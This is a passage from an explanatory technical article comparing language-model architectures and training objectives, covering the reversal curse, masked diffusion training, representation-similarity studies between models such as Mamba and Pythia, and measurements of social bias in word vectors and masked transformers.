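These experiments support Betker's view when it comes to average performance. Architectures trained on the same text usually score within a few points of each other, and changing the text can affect scores far more. The experiments also show clear exceptions, mostly when a model has to use information from its prompt, such as a phone number or which person has which attribute. These differences are large for models without attention but smaller for hybrids, which make up most of the non-transformer language models in use.

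No published study seems to have counted how often language models of different architecture trained on the same text fail on the same questions, let alone how often they give the same wrong answer. Overall scores are not enough to work out this overlap. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Waleffe's transformer got 49.9% of the exam questions wrong and Mamba-2 got 51.3% wrong. Both models could therefore have missed the same 1.2% of the questions, the same 49.9%, or any share in between. If their errors were independent, the share would be about 25.6%.

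The similar scores on the reformatted exam questions make it plausible that the models know many of the same facts, but don't prove it, since models can know different facts and still score the same. On long phone books, however, the transformer made almost no errors, so it and Mamba-2 could have had almost none in common.

The weights of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are public, so anyone could make much of the missing count cheaply by giving both models the same tests and recording which questions each gets wrong. The baseline would be expensive because it requires training another 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from a different seed. Michaelov and colleagues have released six seeds of each of their three architectures, which would allow a full comparison at small scale. But those models have fewer than 170 million parameters and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so they would fail most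 questions that test knowledge or reasoning, and their shared errors would be weak evidence about larger models.

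## The reversal curse: a shared failure that depends on the training objective

The transformers, Mamba models and hybrids in those comparisons all learned by predicting the next token. If that objective causes a failure, all of them will share it, and comparing them will not reveal the cause. The reversal curse looks like such a failure. A language model that has learned "A is B" from its training text can answer a question that gives A and asks for B, but often cannot answer one that gives B and asks for A.

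### Facts learned in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used invented facts about 60 fictitious people, so that no model would have seen them before. One such fact was that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description for half of the people and after it for the other half. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter transformer from OpenAI, on these sentences and then asked it about the facts in new wording.

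| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When GPT-3 had been trained only on sentences that put a person's name before their description, and was then given the description, it assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the list. Berglund and colleagues added 30 people whose facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed. They also varied the model's size and training settings, used a much larger dataset, and repeated the test on Meta's Llama, but accuracy on reversed questions stayed near zero. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports the same failure in controlled pretraining experiments, regardless of model size or data size, so fine-tuning is not the cause.

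The reversal curse affects how a model uses facts stored in its weights. If the prompt contains "A is B", a model such as GPT-4 can easily deduce "B is A". The Mamba models that failed on long phone books had a different problem, because they lost information that was in the prompt.

Berglund and colleagues also tested for the curse on real facts. They asked GPT-4 to name a parent of each of 1,000 celebrities, and it was right 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they asked it to name the child of each of those parents, it was right only 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers could not check how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text. GPT-4 might also have learned in post-training to avoid revealing information about individuals. But Llama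 models without such post-training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### How newer models do

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The answer to a direct question comes later in the Wikipedia passage than the detail given in the question, and the answer to a reverse question comes earlier. If the passage says that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the reverse question is which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions correctly and 74% of the reverse ones.

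The gap is therefore much smaller than in the celebrity test, though the tests use different facts and their scores aren't directly comparable. A high score on reverse questions also doesn't show that a model can reverse facts. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out that web-scale training text probably contains the most common facts in both directions, which hides the curse. Consistent with this, Calderon and colleagues found that the models had much more trouble recalling obscure facts than popular ones.

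The models did as well on reverse questions as on direct ones when they could choose from four options. Reasoning before answering also narrowed the gap. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored these facts but cannot always recall them. However, both aids let a model answer by using the fact in its forward direction. Once "Oasis" is among the options or has come up in the model's reasoning, the model only has to check whether Oasis leads to the Boardwalk.

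### What the next-token loss leaves out

Suppose that every document consists of two names, a pupil and then that pupil's teacher. The corpus contains "Anna Boris" and "Clara David" equally often. The next-token loss on the first document is

$$-\log p(\text{Anna}) - \log p(\text{Boris} \mid \text{Anna}).$$

A model reaches the lowest possible average loss, 0.693 nats, if it gives Anna and Clara 50% each as the first name and gives the correct second name 100%. The loss doesn't include $p(\text{Anna} \mid \text{Boris})$, the probability of Anna when the model is asked for the pupil of Boris. One model could therefore give Anna 99% and another 1%, and both would still have a loss of 0.693 nats. As with the broken strings of a's and b's in Reizinger's experiment, the training data don't determine how a model answers the reversed question.

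The forward probabilities do imply the answer, by Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{Anna} \mid \text{Boris}) = \frac{p(\text{Anna})\,p(\text{Boris} \mid \text{Anna})}{\sum_a p(a)\,p(\text{Boris} \mid a)} = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1.$$

But this calculation has to consider every possible pupil $a$, and next-token training on these documents never requires the network to do it. A model that reasons in writing can do something similar for a few candidates.

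*The Factorization Curse* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) generalises the reversal curse. The probability of a text of $D$ tokens can be written as a product of conditional probabilities in $D!$ ways, one for each order of predicting the tokens. For the true distribution all these products are equal, but a model that has learned one order perfectly may do badly on another.

The same asymmetry appears in the weights. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) proves for a one-layer transformer that training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B but not the weight from B to A. The proof also covers a bilinear model, which scores pairs of tokens with a single matrix and has no attention, so attention does not cause the curse in this setting. The curse also appeared in experiments with transformers of different depths and with different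 position encodings.

*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues that the next-token loss is the same for a corpus and its mirror image, apart from details such as tokenisation. So although the objective makes a model learn a fact in only one direction, the word order in the training data determines which direction that is.

### Training a model to fill in blanks

For a document made of two names, A and B, averaging the masked-diffusion objective over all masking rates gives

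$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p(A) + \log p(B \mid A)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log p(B) + \log p(A \mid B)\big].$$

The first bracket is the next-token objective, and the second is the same objective in the opposite order. The training objective now includes the missing term, $\log p(A \mid B)$.

Kitouni and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by comparing next-token training with masking at a randomly chosen rate, a form of masked diffusion. In one task, the models learned arbitrary pairs of keys and values, then had to give the value for a key (forward) or the key for a value (backward). In another, they learned biographies of 10,000 fictional people and had to give a birth date for a name or a name for a birth date. The last task used Wikipedia passages and models of 100 million parameters. The table shows the percentage of exact answers.

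| Task | Next-token, forward | Next-token, backward | Random-rate masking, forward | Random-rate masking, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Fictional biographies | 100 | 0 | 100 | 68 |
| Wikipedia facts | 14 | 4.3 | 11 | 7.9 |

On the artificial tasks, changing the objective turned complete failure into substantial or complete success. On Wikipedia, backward accuracy rose only slightly, and forward accuracy fell from 14% to 11%. Scale helped less than the objective did, since Mistral 7B, a next-token model with 70 times as many parameters, scored 21% forward but only 5.2% backward. The reverse direction also took longer to learn. In the biography task, backward accuracy was still rising many passes through the data after forward accuracy reached 100%.

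In these main experiments, Kitouni and colleagues used an architecture suited to each objective, so the architecture might have caused the difference. They also ran the experiments with one architecture for all the objectives and got consistent results.

A model trained with context on both sides can still do poorly in both directions. BERT, an older kind of language model, also fills in blanks, but it hides a fixed share of the tokens. On the keys and values, this method scored 21% forward and 22% backward. A fixed rate seldom hides all of a long name, so the network rarely has to produce a full name from the surrounding text alone. It also gets no practice with texts that are mostly blank.

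The training objective also affected planning. In one puzzle, several paths lead away from a starting point, and the model must write out the one that ends at a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because each later step follows from the previous one. A model trained on next-token prediction learned the later steps but guessed the first, so it scored 50%, which is chance. A model trained with random-rate masking scored 100%.

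### LLaDA and the previous line of a poem

In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. They also trained autoregressive models on the same data, and at 1 billion parameters the two kinds had the same architecture. The diffusion models matched the autoregressive ones overall across six standard tests, so changing the objective, like changing the architecture, made little difference to the average.

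The reversal test was different. A model gets one line of a poem and has to produce the next line or the previous one.

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA's accuracy is 6.4 points lower on previous lines than on next lines, compared with drops of 48.4 points for GPT-4o and 37.9 for Qwen2.5. But most of that contrast comes from LLaDA's low score on next lines, and it leads Qwen2.5 by only 4.4 points on previous lines. The three models also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. Qwen2.5 was trained on 18 trillion tokens, nearly eight times as many as LLaDA. A cleaner test would put the same questions to the autoregressive models that Nie and colleagues trained on LLaDA's data.

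When asked for the previous line, GPT-4o failed 65.7% of the time and LLaDA 57.6%, so both must have failed on at least 23.3% of the questions. LLaDA's better score doesn't mean that it would get most of GPT-4o's missed questions right.

### Why masked training transfers to the reversed question

When masked training turns "A is B" into "____ is B", the network learns to find A to the left of B. But the reversed question is "B is ____", with the gap on the right. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls an explanation based only on the objective "incomplete", and partly credits the network's shared weights and the way it encodes position.

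In the one-layer transformer they analyse, a token B at position $j$ adds

$$\alpha_{ij}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score of A at a blank in position $i$. $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly B counts as evidence for A, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that the blank pays to B. If the network encodes only relative positions, $Y_{A,B}$ is the same wherever B stands. Training on "____ is B" raises it, and "B is ____" can then use it, provided that the blank still pays B enough attention. Next-token training on "A is B" raises $Y_{B,A}$ instead, which is a different entry in the matrix.

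Jeon and colleagues checked this by training one-layer diffusion models on pairs of letters in a single order, varying only the position encoding. In texts of 10 tokens, all the versions scored at least 98% in the trained order. The table gives their accuracy in the reverse order.

| Position encoding | How position enters | Reverse accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | Added to each token, so B looks different in each place | 11.5% |
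| RoPE | Rotates the vectors that attention compares | 43.1% |
| ALiBi | Adds a term for distance to the attention score | 99.8% |

A one-layer autoregressive model scored 0% in the reverse direction. So an architectural feature made a very large difference, but only once the training objective had supplied a signal to pass on. The curse also appears in autoregressive transformers that use relative position encodings.

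The proofs cover one layer, but real models are deeper. Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaDA, which uses RoPE, on parent-child facts stated in one direction. The probability of the right answer to reversed questions rose steadily but remained below that for forward questions.

Removing the signal has the effect this account predicts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied two ways of training models to fill in blanks. The first was masked training of a network that uses the text on both sides of a blank. The second used an ordinary autoregressive transformer, which uses only earlier text, and changed the training text instead. The model received a statement with a gap, such as "____ > B", followed by the complete statement "A > B", and the loss counted only the complete statement. B was therefore already in the model's context when it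 had to predict A.

In each dataset, the models saw many facts in both directions and some only as "A > B". They then had to complete "B <" for the one-way facts. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored near zero, even though the two-way facts showed that the relation could be reversed.

| Dataset | Masked network | Autoregressive, with gaps in the text | Either method, if A is never hidden |
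|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

When training hid the relation and B but never A, accuracy fell to zero everywhere. A model has to be trained to predict A, but this was not always enough for the masked network. On the artificial facts, it succeeded reliably only when training sometimes hid A and sometimes hid B.

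Coda-Forno and colleagues then tested whether the successful models had stored a fact and its reverse as one fact or two. They compared a network's internal states when it answered "A > ?" and "B < ?". The two states were far apart, and a linear classifier could not reliably tell a fact and its reverse from other pairs of facts. This suggests that the network stores the two directions separately, although the classifier could have missed a more complicated link between them. Separate storage also fits Jeon's account, in which predicting B from A and predicting A from B use different entries of $Y$.

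### Keeping the objective and changing the text

Developers can also train models on facts in both directions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* proposes adding reversed copies of the text to the training data. Reversing text token by token worked poorly in Kitouni's experiments. It turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so the model learns to begin with the surname, while a normal answer begins with "Mary". This method still scored 0% in the backward direction on the keys and values. Keeping each name intact while reversing the order of the pieces solved the task, and *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* reports that reversing random segments of text also helps.

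Training on reversed text can also teach a model falsehoods, because "Alice likes Bob" does not imply "Bob likes Alice". When Kitouni and colleagues reversed the names in one-way relationships without marking the text as reversed, the model swapped the roles in 44% of its answers. Adding markers around the reversed text reduced this to zero.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, add statements that link a person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and use no reversed facts. These statements contain no information about whom Alice married, but they change which solution training tends to reach. The researchers prove that in a simplified one-layer transformer, the reverse links in the best solution are zero without these statements and positive with them.

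In practice the wording mattered a great deal. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama on 100 invented married couples. The plain sentence about Alice's name did not help, but "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" raised reverse accuracy from near zero to about 50%. That sentence nearly states the reversed fact, with a description of Bob in place of his name, so the result is less surprising than it first seems.

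The method is also fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% for one-token names but 10% for three-token names. It also varied with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. Reverse accuracy was 12% with a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. The model sometimes learned a shortcut, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. Still, Ma and colleagues show that a next-token model can avoid the curse even without reversed facts in the data.

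### What each cause contributes

Models trained on the same key-value pairs had a backward accuracy of 0% under one objective and 100% under another. This contradicts Betker's claim, unless "the dataset" also includes which parts of a text a model must predict from which others. Coda-Forno's results give some support to this broader definition, since adding gaps to the text reduced the reversal curse without changing the architecture. But two developers can download the same web pages and choose different gaps, so under this definition the same pages can produce different datasets.

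The data determine which facts the curse affects. A second autoregressive model trained on different text would also have the curse, but it might fail on different facts. If its corpus included a sentence that began with Mary Lee Pfeiffer and ended with Tom Cruise, it could name her son, which GPT-4 could not do.

There is less evidence on architecture. No published study seems to have tested the reversal curse on Mamba, RWKV or another recurrent language model. The closest is *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025), which found that the convolution in Mamba's layers makes it hard for the network to recognise symmetrical patterns, such as a sequence that matches another in reverse. That task tests patterns in the input rather than facts learned in training. Recurrent models and hybrids probably have the curse too, because the next-token loss has the same missing term in any architecture and the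 bilinear model has the curse without attention. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid on Berglund's fictitious facts, which fill only 3,600 short documents, would test this.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* proposes that the curse arises because transformers represent the same concept inconsistently in different roles and entangle it with other concepts. It reports that a design based on JEPA, which predicts internal representations instead of tokens, overcomes the curse. But that design changes both what the network predicts and how it computes, so its success does not show that the transformer architecture caused the failure.

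*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gives clearer evidence that architecture matters, but for a related failure. Small models can get a reversal wrong even when the prompt states the fact. For example, after reading who Michael's son is, they may prefer the wrong name when asked who the son's father is. A network that conditions on summaries of whole sentences showed less of this bias than GPT-2, though both models improved at almost the same rate on questions in the original order.

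A hybrid trained on next tokens therefore looks like a poor choice for someone who wants a second model without the first one's reversal failures, and a diffusion model trained from scratch looks better. A diffusion model converted from an autoregressive one, such as DiffusionGemma, is harder to judge. It may still have the curse for facts that appeared only in its training data before the conversion, though nobody seems to have tested this.

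Two models that share the curse may still give different wrong answers. GPT-3 answered Berglund's reversed questions no more accurately than a model giving random names, and two models that guess at random from a long list will usually disagree. Someone comparing their answers could then see that something is wrong, although neither model would supply the right name.

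## What comparisons of internal representations show

The experiments so far mostly compared networks' outputs. Researchers also compare how networks represent their inputs, since two architectures that learned the same thing from the same data might organise it in the same way. A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes for that input. Two models' lists can differ in length, and numbers in the same position have no special connection, so researchers compare how each model arranges a shared set of inputs.

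Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how closely two arrangements match, ignoring rotation and overall size. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' representations, with one row per input and every column shifted to average zero, the score runs from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

For example, suppose one model places "cat", "dog" and "car" at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, and another places them at 0, 4 and 5. Their CKA is 0.62.

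Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs lie closest together. It is the share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all inputs. In the same example with $k=1$, "cat" and "car" keep "dog" as their nearest neighbour, but the nearest neighbour of "dog" changes from "cat" to "car", so the overlap is two thirds.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which should be active on any one token. Researchers can check whether a feature in one model is active on the same tokens as a feature in another. If each feature is active on 100 tokens, and both are active on 50 of the same tokens, their Jaccard similarity (the number of tokens on which both are active divided by the number on which at least one is) is 50/150, or about 0.33.

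### Convergence on a model of the world

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that capable networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when their architectures, objectives and data differ. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this comparison, pictures and text are the shadows, and the world that produces them is the real object.

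Huh and colleagues' view differs from Betker's claim that models behave alike because they share a dataset. If Betker is right, there is no particular reason for a model trained only on photographs to resemble one trained only on text. If Huh and colleagues are right, the two should grow more alike as they improve, and training a second model on different data would make it only slightly more independent of the first, as long as both datasets described the same world. The two views also differ on false beliefs common on the web. A model that approximates its dataset will repeat them, while a model of the world should eventually drop them. Huh and colleagues suggest that false statements may become rarer with scale if the training data are varied and informative enough.

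Their mathematical argument concerns models that learn which observations occur together. Under idealised conditions, the best such model represents observations $a$ and $b$ so that

$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c.$$

Suppose dogs and leashes each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, five times as often as chance would predict. The logarithm of that ratio is $\log 5$, about 1.6, whether the model learns from pictures or from descriptions. This holds only if every picture and description captures the scene completely. Real pictures and descriptions don't, and Huh and colleagues accept that models can't converge on information that only one of them receives.

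"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that fewer solutions work for many tasks than for a few, that larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and that networks prefer simple solutions. Among 78 vision models with varied architectures, objectives and data, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also matched vision models more closely when one was given captions and the other the corresponding pictures. But the overlap reached only 0.16, so on average the two models shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours.

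### What survives the criticism

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size alone can raise similarity scores. CKA, a common similarity measure, gives higher scores when representations have more dimensions relative to the number of inputs, even if the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so a high score by chance is more likely.

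Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions, repeated the calculation, and used the shuffled scores as the new baseline. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. Chance explains little of that overlap, since two unrelated models would share about 1% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall arrangement.

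Later papers disagree about what this means. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) connected all the inputs by the shortest possible set of links. More capable models shared more of these links, which suggests that their similarity extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The trend weakened when the lengths of the links also had to match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) searched collections of up to 15 million items. Larger collections contained closer matches for both the picture model and the text model, but the two models' closest matches were no longer the same items.

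The newest reply, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), attributes much of the conflict to the choice of test. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger collection, so the neighbour test requires finer agreement. Overlap stays roughly stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection. About 88% of the links shared in You's type of test join an item to its nearest neighbour, so that test mostly repeats the neighbour test.

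Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger's correction can itself reverse a trend. For one family of language models, it changed the trend between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the corrected trend stayed positive. It is therefore still unclear whether overall arrangements converge, but the evidence for coarse agreement about neighbours is fairly strong.

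### Mamba and Pythia

We can learn little about the effect of architecture by comparing representations of pictures and captions. Comparing Mamba with the Pythia transformers is a better test, since both were trained on much the same text with the same tokenizer.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, found that a single direction in representation space accounts for a large share of the variation between tokens in Pythia, while the variation in Mamba is spread much more evenly. The hybrid Jamba2 provides good evidence that attention causes this difference. Its leading direction becomes more dominant after each attention layer and less dominant over the Mamba layers that follow. Training data can't explain that contrast, because all the layers were trained on the same data.

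However, the difference had little effect on what simple classifiers could identify from the representations. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained classifiers to identify facts such as a person's occupation, then removed the directions in which the representations varied most. The classifiers' accuracy fell by similar amounts in both architectures.

Across 10,000 tokens of web text, Pythia and Mamba also had high overlap among each token's ten nearest neighbours at corresponding depths. Pythia reached this level of agreement after 5,000 training steps, about 4% of its training, whereas its overall geometry took about 25% to settle. This suggests that the two architectures quickly learn the same basic organisation of text. But the match is limited evidence of similarity, because Pythia reached it with most of its learning still to do. Some of the overlap may come from simple facts such as which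 tokens are the same word.

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba with a 70-million-parameter Pythia on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They concluded that 99.98% of Mamba's features aligned with a Pythia feature.

That figure depends on a lenient definition. For each of 12,288 Mamba features, the researchers took the best match among 32,768 Pythia features and called the pair aligned if its Jaccard similarity was above 0.35. They chose this threshold after seeing that all the best matches scored between 0.234 and 0.411. If two features are active equally often, they share only about 52% of their active tokens at a score of 0.35, and about 58% at the highest score, 0.411.

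Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no baseline from random pairs, and one could change how the result is interpreted. A Pythia feature that was active on every token would score 0.40 with any Mamba feature active on 40% of tokens, whatever that feature represented. Such features should be rare in a good sparse autoencoder, but the study counts a feature as active whenever its activation is above zero. The result therefore shows that almost every Mamba feature has a partial match by this measure, but it doesn't show that the matched features are nearly identical. Nagaraj and colleagues do cite an earlier study, *Towards Universality* (2024), that used correlations and found broadly similar features in the two architectures.

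### What predicts similarity among image models

Some studies of image models suggest a larger role for architecture. *The Triangle of Similarity* (Sirikova and Chan, 2026) compared convolutional networks and transformers on 5,000 small photographs and found that architectural family was the main predictor of similarity. The transformers resembled each other even though some had learned from labels, some from captions and some from pictures alone. But the sample was small and the training data varied, so the experiment can't separate the effects of architecture and data. In a related test, CKA and a second measure disagreed substantially on 4 of 21 pairs.

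Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. They used CKA to measure how similar each pair of models' representations were on each dataset, then checked whether the pairs that were most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another. The correlation between datasets averaged 0.756. It was highest among models trained without labels or captions, while architecture and size made little difference.

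This result is about consistency, and two models can be consistently different, so it doesn't directly contradict Sirikova and Chan. The training objective was also confounded with the data, since only models trained on captioned pictures had used the largest datasets. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) found that overlap in datasets and overlap in tasks both increase similarity.

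In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained two convolutional designs, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on the same artificial images, in which two features predicted the label equally well. Both designs favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Even before training, a simple classifier could decode colour from the networks most easily, then shape, then texture. Since the data did not determine which feature a network would favour, the two designs seem to have favoured the same ones because they had a similar inductive bias, and a transformer might favour others.

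Similarity scores depend as much on the test inputs as on the models. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found low CKA between Mamba and Pythia on general web text but high CKA on sentences about a single relation, such as people and their occupations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two models can match on one distribution of inputs and differ elsewhere. A high score on ordinary web pages is therefore weak evidence that two models match on rare prompts, such as attempts to get around a model's safety training.

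### Similar representations and different answers

Neither kind of similarity guarantees the other. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$ and then by $W_2$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 M^{-1})(M W_1),$$

so a second network can give exactly the same outputs with a differently shaped representation in the middle.

Models with similar representations can also give different answers. Suppose two models each represent a prompt by two numbers, 10 or −10 for its topic and 1 or −1 for the answer "yes" or "no". If the models agree on every topic but their answers are unrelated, their CKA is 0.9999, yet they give the same answer only half the time. CKA gives most weight to the directions with the most variation, and the answer may depend on a direction with very little.

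Hermann and Lampinen similarly found that trained networks that had learned both an easy and a hard feature had representations most like those of networks that had learned only the easy one. The similarity score largely failed to reflect whether a network had learned the hard feature.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested language models on 800 questions about maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each model's layers at the point where a simple classifier could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and it fell by more than 0.40 in 89 of 91 pairs.

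Usama and Chang took both measurements at the last token of the question, before the models had written anything, so the divergence they call a "generation gap" is between earlier and later layers. It may partly reflect the models' different vocabularies, because the last layers prepare the model to choose the next token. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since the paper elsewhere gives an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

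Their other results are a more direct reason to doubt that models with similar representations behave similarly. CKA in the middle layers averaged 0.951 on questions two models answered differently and 0.906 on questions they answered the same way. It was also higher on hard questions than on easy ones, except in maths. However, these comparisons use different sets of questions, which can itself change CKA. CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, so a high raw score can occur without training.

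These models were all transformers. Mamba and Pythia differ more in design, and the neighbourhoods in their representations also match closely, but in Jelassi's experiments the smallest Pythia model copied text better than the largest Mamba. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared the representations passed from layer to layer, not the recurrent state where Mamba has to store a phone number. Usama and Chang recommend choosing models for a group by how their outputs differ, which requires counting how often the models fail on the same questions.

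## Social biases in different architectures trained on similar text

Social bias allows a direct comparison of behaviour, because researchers have measured it in very different designs, starting before the first transformer.

### Associations in word vectors

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, looked for stereotypes in word vectors. A word vector is a list of about 300 numbers that an algorithm derives from the words that appear near a given word in a corpus. Psychologists measure implicit associations by timing how fast people pair two concepts. Instead of reaction time, the researchers used the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is high for words that appear in similar contexts.

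Let $A$ be a set of pleasant words and $B$ a set of unpleasant ones. The association of a word $w$ is

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b).$$

If "rose" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.10 with the unpleasant ones, its association is 0.20. The test then compares two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, such as flowers and insects:

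$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}.$$

This effect size, which cannot exceed 2, was 1.41 for European American names compared with African American names, with the European American names closer to the pleasant words. The test measures only a difference, so it does not show whether one set of names is close to pleasant words, the other is close to unpleasant ones, or both.

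Caliskan and colleagues tested for social biases in GloVe vectors, which an algorithm fits to counts of nearby words in 840 billion tokens of web text. They repeated the tests on word2vec vectors, which come from a small network trained on about 100 billion tokens of Google News to predict which words occur together.

| Test | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers or insects, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.50 | 1.54 |
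| Male or female names, career or family | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Maths or arts, male or female | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| European or African American names, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Young or old people's names, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.21 | −0.08 |

The two methods agree closely on the first three tests. They differ on the last two, which depend on less common names, and Caliskan and colleagues point out that such names are infrequent in the smaller corpus. Because both the algorithm and the corpus changed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

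The most consistent pattern was in how jobs were associated with gender. The two methods' scores for how strongly a job was linked to women had a correlation of 0.88. GloVe's scores also had a correlation of 0.90 with the actual share of women in 50 US occupations.

### Masked and autoregressive transformers

Transformers compute a different vector for a word in each sentence, so later tests used whole sentences. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "John ran into his old football friend" and the same sentence about Shaniqua. The dataset has 1,508 pairs covering nine kinds of bias, including race, religion, age and disability.

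The test was designed for masked language models, which fill in blanks. It hides the shared words $u_i$ one at a time and adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives them:

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid U_{\setminus u_i}, M).$$

$U_{\setminus u_i}$ is the rest of the shared words, and $M$ is the words that differ, here "John" and "his" or "Shaniqua" and "her". The model never predicts $M$, so a rare name doesn't lower the score directly. The final result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyping sentence scores higher. A model without these stereotypes should get 50%.

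BERT scored 60.5, RoBERTa 64.1 and ALBERT 67.0, and all three were above 50 in every category. BERT and ALBERT were both trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books but differ by 6.5 points, so the corpus alone did not determine the size of the bias. ALBERT also scored higher than RoBERTa, whose training text included web pages linked from Reddit as well. Nangia and colleagues note that BERT was the smallest of the three and the weakest on most other tasks, so it may have learned less of everything, including stereotypes.

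Comparisons within individual categories are less precise. BERT scored 61.7 on disability and ALBERT scored 81.7, but that category has only 60 pairs, so the gap amounts to 12 pairs.

In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) used one scale to measure the gender associations of strongly stereotyped jobs in the text of Wikipedia, in the older word2vec and GloVe vectors, and in representations of Wikipedia from BERT, a newer transformer model. The associations matched common US stereotypes except for "librarian", and that exception appeared only in results that involved Wikipedia. Because it appeared both in the raw word counts and in BERT's representations of the same text, it is slight evidence that the data is the cause.

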